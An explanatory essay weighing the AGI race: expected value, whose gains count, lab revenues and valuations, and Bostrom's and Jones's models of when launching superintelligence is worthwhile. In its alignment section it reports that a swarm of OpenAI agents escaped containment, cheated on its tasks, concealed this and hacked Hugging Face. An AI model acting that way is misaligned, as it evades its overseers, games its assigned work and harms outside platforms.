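# Is the race to AGI worth the risk? How to weigh the labs' gains, the danger, and outcomes with several winners

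## What the race is, and how to set up the question

The race to AGI is the competition among a small group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most or all of people's intellectual work at least as well as they can. Several of the people who run these companies warn that the project could end very badly. On September 12, 2026, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the idea, Axios reported (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Their companies kept competing. By the third week of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models (Mowshowitz,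 *AI #195*, 2026), and Anthropic had listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). If the people closest to the technology think it is dangerous enough to slow down, is it worth racing to build it?

### The terms and the racers

How close AGI is depends on how strictly one reads the definition. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, has called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged model far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others they find easy. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard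 Epoch sets for an employee. Tasks from one employer are a narrow test, but they do measure whether a model can do an employee's work, and the results suggest that AGI had not quite arrived by late 2026.

Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that makes the next one better. People use "recursive self-improvement" for two different stages. Amodei applies it to AI's growing part in building new models, which he thinks has sped up the whole field since about the summer of 2026. Hashim and colleagues reserve it for the point when AI can train a more powerful successor on its own.

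There is decent evidence that the milder stage has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the speed-up. It also judged that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up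 may also hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It can fail even when nobody intends harm. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed it. The swarm hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nobody was hurt. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be less severe than what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of human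 control.

Five American companies are frontier labs, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Europe has Mistral. Any such list involves some judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, covered nine developers in July and left out Moonshot and Tencent. Both appear in the weekly rankings of Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of those rankings, shows Google in the top three places for the week of November 16, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. These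 votes measure what users like, and that is only loosely related to what a model can do.

Several of the Chinese developers have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behavior) anyone can download and run. Once people have copied such a model, its developer can't switch it off as it could a model running only on its own servers, so these releases permanently increase the number of people who have a given capability.

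### Expected value

The usual starting point for judging a gamble is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. For example, an oil company can drill a well for $10 million, with a 20% chance of striking oil worth $100 million and an 80% chance of finding nothing. The expected value is 0.2 × $100 million − $10 million, or $10 million, so the well is worth drilling even though it will probably come up dry. But if 2 of those 80 percentage points are the chance of a blowout that does $1 billion of damage, the expected value drops by $20 million, to −$10 million. A rare outcome can outweigh all the others if it is bad enough, which is why so much of the argument over AGI concerns the worst case instead of the most likely one.

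Expected value is better suited to decisions about oil wells than to decisions about AGI. It requires measuring every outcome in a common unit, and people don't agree on how to value extinction. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as no worse than a certain loss of $1. A company that drills hundreds of wells can accept that because its luck evens out over time, but humanity won't get hundreds of tries at surviving AGI. Anyone reluctant to risk everything on one try will want an expected value well above zero before going ahead.

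We can't say whether the race is worth the risk until we decide whose gains and losses to count and what alternative to compare the race with. This would be true even if we knew the probability and value of every outcome.

### Whose payoff counts

One option is to count only the lab's owners, who want a return on their shares. A government might count its own citizens, and would then care a great deal about which country gets AGI first. Counting everyone alive today includes people who have much to gain from speed. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone with such a disease, a delay can be as bad as a disaster. Counting all future people favors caution instead, because extinction would take away their whole future and a decade's delay only a tiny part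 of it.

Which of these groups to count is an ethical choice that no measurement can settle. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about the race because they count different groups.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer can depend on whose gains and losses we count. Suppose a lab's AGI project has a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it goes well, the world gains $50 trillion, of which the lab's owners get $2 trillion. A catastrophe costs the world $1,000 trillion. It costs the owners $1 trillion, counting their company and the value they put on their own lives.

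- For the owners: 0.9 × $2 trillion − 0.1 × $1 trillion = +$1.7 trillion
- For the world: 0.9 × $50 trillion − 0.1 × $1,000 trillion = −$55 trillion

Both lines describe the same project at the same odds, but their signs differ because the owners collect 4% of the gain and bear only 0.1% of the loss. If they bore 4% of the loss, or $40 trillion, their total would be −$2.2 trillion and they would have the same reason as everyone else to call the project off. As things stand, the owners come out ahead if the chance of catastrophe is below about 67%, while the world comes out ahead only if it is below about 5%. Between those two figures, a lab that served only its owners would go ahead at everyone else's expense.

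Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. With pollution, courts can sometimes make the polluter pay, so the cost falls on whoever made the decision. That remedy works badly for AGI, since a company cannot lose more than it owns and an extinction leaves nobody to sue. The people who run AI labs would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful, and the $1 trillion already includes that reason. But a person who cares only about surviving counts their own death and ignores the other eight billion. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026, he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked, of "gambling with our lives". The word "our" is central to his complaint because most of the people whose lives are at stake have no say in the gamble.

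If AGI carried almost no risk, a lab interested only in profit might well invest too little in it rather than too much, because $48 trillion of the benefits in the example go to people other than the owners.

Real labs behave like these owners to some extent. The Future of Life Institute warns that competition may reward profits over safety. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But Berkowitz reported that Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety work, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The retreat from the pledges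 probably deserves more weight than an executive's account of his own company's sacrifices, but labs do sometimes give up money. The owners' sum is therefore more useful for measuring the pressure on a lab than for predicting everything the lab will do.

### Compared with what

The figure of −$55 trillion is the project's value relative to a world in which nobody builds AGI, whose value is set at zero. Other possible comparisons are with a world in which everyone builds AGI more slowly, or one in which this lab steps aside while its rivals carry on. The table extends the invented example to all of these cases. It assumes that going slowly reduces both the benefits and the risk, and that the lab is more careful than the rivals who would take its place.

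| Course of action | Chance of catastrophe | World's gain if all goes well | Expected value for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab races alongside its rivals | 10% | $50 trillion | −$55 trillion |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone builds AGI more slowly | 4% | $45 trillion | +$3.2 trillion |
| The lab steps aside and its rivals race on | 12% | $50 trillion | −$76 trillion |

The lab's decision to race costs $55 trillion compared with a world without AGI and $58.2 trillion compared with a slower race, but it gains $21 trillion compared with stepping aside. So a critic who calls the race a terrible bet and a lab director who says the lab makes the world safer can both be right, if they are making different comparisons. The director's claim is easier to overturn. If the lab's presence mainly makes its rivals hurry, and the risk without it would be 9%, stepping aside becomes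 the better choice by $10.5 trillion.

People often switch between comparisons without noticing. Amodei writes that not building the technology either "deprives humanity of benefits" or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. These outcomes can't both happen, because the first requires that nobody builds AGI and the second that somebody does. His case for Anthropic itself uses the comparison in the last row of the table. He argues that a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, though he grants that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race with a full stop. He likens the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping the car.

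Some rows of the table may not be available. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. Martin sees a collective fatalism in the industry, a belief that if somebody can invent the technology, somebody eventually will. If that is right, the second row is unavailable. But people can change what they do, so the belief needs to be argued for. Which rows are available also depends on who is choosing. A single lab can slow its own work at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, but it cannot make the others follow. On its own, it can choose only the first row or the last. The middle rows require an agreement among companies, or governments willing to impose one.

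Amodei's deeper objection is to asking whether the benefits of AI are worth the risks. He says that to ask this is to imagine rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, which is why each row of the table has its own probability. But however much care can lower the risk, somebody still has to compare the courses of action at the risk each one carries, and a lab controls only its own precautions.

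### One winner or several

The example treats "going well" as a single outcome, but it could be at least two. In a single-winner outcome, one company, state or AI system ends up with dominant power. In a multipolar outcome, several of them hold AGI and none dominates. Reaching AGI first doesn't determine which outcome follows. The first lab might have four rivals level with it by the end of the year, or it might use recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate all rivals permanently. In November 2026 the frontier looked more like the case with close rivals, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matching Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index soon after Anthropic's release, as Mowshowitz observed.

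The distinction between one winner and several changes how much each outcome is worth as well as how likely it is, and the change in worth differs for each group. A lab's owners would like to be the single winner, would get little from a rival's victory, and would see competition reduce their profits if there were several winners. A government ranks the outcomes similarly, with countries in place of companies. For most people alive, the value of a single winner depends on how it uses its power, and the value of several winners depends on the terms on which they live together. A single winner can also be a catastrophe for everyone, including the company that built it, if the dominant power is an AI system that nobody controls.

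## Estimating what a lab stands to earn

The owners in the invented example gained $2 trillion if AGI went well. The stock market briefly valued a real lab at about that much on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in the largest listing in history. According to CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the shares cost $83 in the offering and rose as high as $114.99, which made the company worth more than $2 trillion, before slipping back to around $95. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, puts the debut valuation at $1.5 trillion. Buyers took 1.127 billion shares in all, according to Anthropic (2026), which comes to about $93.5 billion at the offering price. At these prices they were paying mostly for profits that Anthropic had yet to make.

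### What the labs earn now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice and at high prices. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity added to the loss. Excluding that charge and the cost of shares given to staff, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue.

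Headlines have reported much larger losses, including more than $80 billion for the year, mostly because of an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, so when the company's value rose, the notes became a bigger debt on paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

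Anthropic's main gamble is how much it has committed to spend. Nolan puts the total at $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes the company describing investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

OpenAI is still private, so its accounts are harder to get. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter series by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. It lost about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. These figures are too old to compare with Anthropic's latest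 quarter, but they show how much a lab can lose while it grows.

*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. When Altman put off the listing that September, he cited safety work and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). Both motives may be real, but the earlier report makes it hard to treat the delay as purely a sacrifice for safety.

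SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which went public in June. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The business spent $16.44 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). Analysts expect capital spending across SpaceX to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

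Google is in a different position because its parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising. Alphabet can pay for AI research out of that business for years, and may be willing to do so if AI threatens search. It also gains when rivals it has invested in do well. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026), an essay by a technology executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, estimates that stakes in private AI companies produced nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026.

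Some of this money is one lab's income and another's cost. For example, SpaceX's AI revenue includes what Anthropic and Google pay to lease its computing capacity. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX's construction program needs customers outside the technology sector. The industry as a whole needs them too, because the labs can't all profit by leasing computing capacity to one another.

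### The $28.5 trillion market

When a company goes public, it usually estimates its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if every possible customer bought from it. In May 2026, SpaceX put its own at $28.5 trillion, slightly less than the yearly output of the US economy. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of SpaceX's estimate. The economist Ryan Cummings called the estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026).

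Four fifths of the total is $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning software for businesses. Graylin points out that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and information technology, and concludes that the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, instead traces the figure to a measurement of the global digital economy. On either reading, SpaceX counts economic activity that AI might affect as if customers would pay that much for AI. SpaceX gives no year for the estimate, leaves out China and Russia, and cautions investors against giving "undue weight" to its market data.

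Anthropic was expected to claim an even larger market, more than $30 trillion, based on all the work AI models could do. In *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, Dina (2026) compares this with the previous year's revenue of 191 listed American technology companies, which was $2.4 trillion.

Estimates like these can also be much too low. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described a worldwide book market of $90 billion, but Amazon went on to sell far more than books. More fundamentally, an investor can't tell from the size of a market what price a lab could charge or how many rivals it would share the customers with.

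### Three ways to divide the gains

Graylin puts the world's white-collar wages at about $30 trillion a year. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of that work, which now costs employers $6 trillion a year, and the AI costs $200 billion to run. What would a lab earn?

If only one lab's AI can do the work, employers have to choose between that lab and their own staff. The lab can charge almost as much as the wages it replaces, as long as employers save enough to make reorganizing worthwhile. In the table below, it charges half of those wages.

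When four labs offer similar systems, each can win customers by undercutting the others. The price falls well below wages, but it can stay above cost if switching suppliers is inconvenient and few newcomers can afford to build a competing model. In this case, the labs charge a tenth of the wages.

Finally, the models may be so alike that customers buy the cheapest. The labs then cut prices until revenue barely covers the cost of running the models.

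| Outcome | Customers pay per year | Leading lab's yearly profit | Customers save per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, no close rival | $3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Four labs share the market | $600 billion | $100 billion | $5.4 trillion |
| Four labs, prices close to cost | $220 billion | $5 billion | $5.78 trillion |

The AI does the same work in every row, yet the leading lab's profit in the first row is 560 times its profit in the last. These profits leave out the cost of developing the models, which the labs in the last row might never recover. Employers who buy the AI wouldn't keep all their savings either, because those who compete with one another would have to pass much of the gain on in lower prices.

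### Whether the first lab could keep its profits

The first row requires a lab to stay ahead of its rivals for years, and the rapid fall in prices so far suggests that this would be difficult. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today will cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two years. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

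If only the leading lab's costs fell, it would make more money, but when rivals can do the same work just as cheaply, the leader has to cut its price or lose customers. It can avoid this for a while by selling something newer, because customers who want the best model may pay a high price for each new release even as last year's abilities become almost free. But the lab then has to keep paying for new models, and its profit on each lasts only until a rival catches up.

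Some evidence suggests that customers care about price. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the chief executive Matt Rogers calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Businesses may be looking at their bills because AI has saved many of them little. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Quality matters too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter partly because OpenAI's models had become relatively better in practice. If a few months of weaker models can slow a lab's growth, its customers aren't very loyal.

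PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, is more optimistic about Anthropic. It estimated in June that the company's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year before. More than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Large businesses build a supplier's model into their own software and procedures, so switching takes effort. But when the whole market is growing, spending can rise quickly even if customers aren't loyal. A better test of loyalty would be whether they stay after a rival offers equal quality at half the price.

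Open-weight models limit what a leading lab can charge. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. A lab whose own model has the same ability can charge only that price plus some extra for convenience or security. Graylin claims that Chinese labs, with a tenth of American training costs, can make a profit even after giving their models away. If so, they could tolerate low prices for longer than an American lab with huge spending commitments. Chinese labs have so far put less pressure on prices for the most difficult work, because their best models trail the leading ones.

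Graylin concludes from all this that the first lab to reach AGI won't capture the windfall it seeks, and compares the labs with Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Cisco was right that the internet would transform the economy, and its revenue kept growing, but its shares fell by more than 86% after March 2000 and didn't recover until December 2025. The comparison is a good warning about paying too much for a growing company. But Graylin also wrote that the labs expected no real profits for another three or four years, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter the essay appeared.

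The best reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan that relies on it, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A lab whose AI sped up research more than its rivals' AI did could pull further ahead each month and end up in the first row of the table. But if every lab speeds up equally, the lead shrinks, because a follower that does research twice as fast needs half the time to reach the leader's current model.

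Even a lab with a clear lead would need enough computing power to profit from it. The first AGI couldn't take over a fifth of the world's office work in a few months if its developer lacked the chips to run it, and Anthropic is already paying extra for computing at short notice. So far, the evidence on the newest models best fits the second row of the table, while the evidence on abilities that are a year or two old fits something close to the third. Any military or political power that came with AGI would be a separate gain.

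### A break-even example

To estimate how much a lab would have to earn to justify its spending, suppose investors put $900 billion into it today, roughly the size of Anthropic's commitments. They want a return of 10% a year, about twice what US government bonds pay. They think the lab has a 50% chance of succeeding and earning a steady profit for ten years, and that they will get nothing back if it fails.

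At a 10% return, $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.14 today. The yearly profit needed is therefore:

$900 billion ÷ (0.5 × 6.14) = $293 billion

The next table repeats the sum for shorter periods and a lower chance of success.

| How long the profits last | Profit needed per year, 50% chance | Profit needed per year, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $293 billion | $732 billion |
| 5 years | $475 billion | $1.19 trillion |
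| 2 years | $1.04 trillion | $2.59 trillion |

Anthropic's annualized adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion, so it would have to grow almost 30-fold to reach the smallest figure here. Of the three outcomes for office work, only the one in which a lab has no close rival would earn it enough to break even. Four labs sharing the market would earn $100 billion a year each, too little to repay $900 billion over ten years even if success were certain. With a 50% chance of success, they could break even if AI took over three fifths of office work instead of one fifth and prices and costs per task stayed the same.

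The example makes the labs' prospects look worse than they are in two ways. Anthropic will spend its money over several years, and much of it will pay for computing that serves existing paying customers. A lab that fails could also lease out its data centers. The example still shows why investors care so much about how long a lead lasts. If the profits last two years instead of ten, the lab needs to earn three and a half times as much each year.

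People who buy shares at today's prices can do a similar calculation. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates what a buyer would earn over ten years by paying $2 trillion for Anthropic. If revenue is about $82 billion next year and then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a government bond pays. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's short history is consistent with either revenue figure.

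### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more nervous in the fall of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers did worse, with the PHLX index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

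Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors in the early November sell-off worried that AI companies would have trouble financing their plans and that the spending wouldn't pay off. They also thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the construction of data centers. Yet two weeks later, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic stock and bid up the price on the first day. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence that investors had given up on AGI, and better evidence that they doubted whether everyone spending money on it would earn that money back.

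### Why the accounts leave out catastrophe

None of those fears was about human extinction, partly because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much harm their company does to others.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is choosing between two projects, each with a 10% chance of failure. Either failure would bankrupt the company, but the second project's failure would also do $100 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion either way, so they have no financial reason to prefer the first project. If the second promises even slightly more profit, they gain by choosing it and ignoring its expected harm to everyone else, which is almost $10 trillion.

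The risk of extinction gives investors little reason to prefer other assets to AI shares, however seriously they take it. Someone who sells AI shares and buys government bonds is protected if the labs go bankrupt, but the bonds would be just as worthless as the shares if everyone died.

Accounting rules have a similar effect. American companies have to record a possible loss in advance only if it is probable and they can reasonably estimate its size. A 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't meet that standard, so it appears in a prospectus as a written warning and doesn't reduce reported profit. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock warning in which a lab offers "no guarantee" that its products won't bring about the collapse of civilization. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's actual filing mentions the danger to humanity only briefly.

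As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty that most companies lack. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This lets its directors turn down a profitable project because it is too dangerous. But the duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up for a given reduction in risk, and it doesn't make shareholders pay for harm beyond the value of their shares. That would require a change in liability law.

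## Estimating what the world could gain, and how much risk that would justify

With the invented numbers in the example, the world came out ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 5%. Several researchers have instead estimated this limit from how long people live, how much they consume and what they will pay to avoid danger. The highest risk they find worth taking ranges from about one in 100,000 to 97%. They disagree less about AI than about which benefits to count, how much each is worth, and to whom.

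### The hoped-for gains

The biggest hope is medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that such medicine might remove. Bostrom doesn't expect weaker AI to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

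The other hope is faster growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers what would happen if AI raised growth to 10%, doubling incomes every seven years. He chose a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) think growth could approach 20% to 30% if machines did all the work, because output could then rise as fast as people added computers and robots.

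### Counting years of life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He counts only people alive today and assumes that without superintelligence they will live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

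If x is the probability that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years of life, slightly more than the 40 years people already expect.

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

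x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of dying before the launch and after a successful one, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 60-year limit would double to 67%, but the 1,400-year limit would rise only from 97% to 99%.

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. His analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity, which has so far continued as each generation died.

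### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They could wait while researchers make AI safer, though some of them would die in the meantime. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, g, every year. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The expected number of years a person has left is then:

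E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the deaths from waiting slightly longer would just cancel out the gain in safety:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

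If t* is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Many people also care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, which changes the formula only by adding the rate to m₀ + r. The table applies both versions to a starting risk of 50%.

| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discount rate | Risk at launch |
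|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Without discounting, the longest waits are in the middle of the table. When research is very fast, a year or two is enough, and when it is very slow, people would die waiting for little improvement. Discounting makes waiting more attractive because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is immediate.

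A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If it were twice as good, the best wait in the second row with discounting would fall from 15.3 years to 5.7. Bostrom also considers people who value an extra year less the more years they already have. Few of us would accept a coin flip that would either double our remaining lifespan or kill us immediately. In his calculations, this reluctance makes the best waits longer, but not dramatically.

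The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. An average of 40 years left, with the same risk of dying every year, means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is less than 0.8% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year. Most people who have decades left will not die in the next few years, so a short delay would lead to about a third as many deaths as in the model. With realistic death rates, the best waits would be longer than those in the table.

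### Moving fast, then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research is unlikely to advance at a constant rate. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it in a controlled setting and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

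Suppose that when AGI first exists, deploying it widely would carry a 20% risk, and that six months of testing would halve that risk. At the model's death rate, about 1.2% of people would die during those six months, but the wait would still raise a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 89%. If the risk had already fallen to 5% and another year of research would only reduce it to 4.5%, waiting would lower the chance from 95% to 93%, because more people would die of ordinary causes than the research would save.

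This is why Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up work before AGI to reach the more productive period sooner. He would also let test results determine the length of the pause, launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

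The case for hurrying through the first stage depends on AGI being safe to study once it exists. The escape of OpenAI's swarm of agents is a reason to doubt this, since a more capable system would presumably be harder to contain. The case also depends on the developer being willing to stop, which is difficult when rivals are only a few months behind.

How long it is best to delay AGI also depends on medical progress and on who is waiting. Bostrom estimates that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without AGI, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off would tend to favor launching sooner.

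### What extra income is worth

Jones gets much lower limits than Bostrom when AI makes people richer without making them live longer, because extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly this happens with a number called gamma (γ). When γ is 1, each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling improves it by half as much as the one before, so even unlimited income could improve a life by only a finite amount. Economists mostly use values of 1 or more.

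In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so using AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

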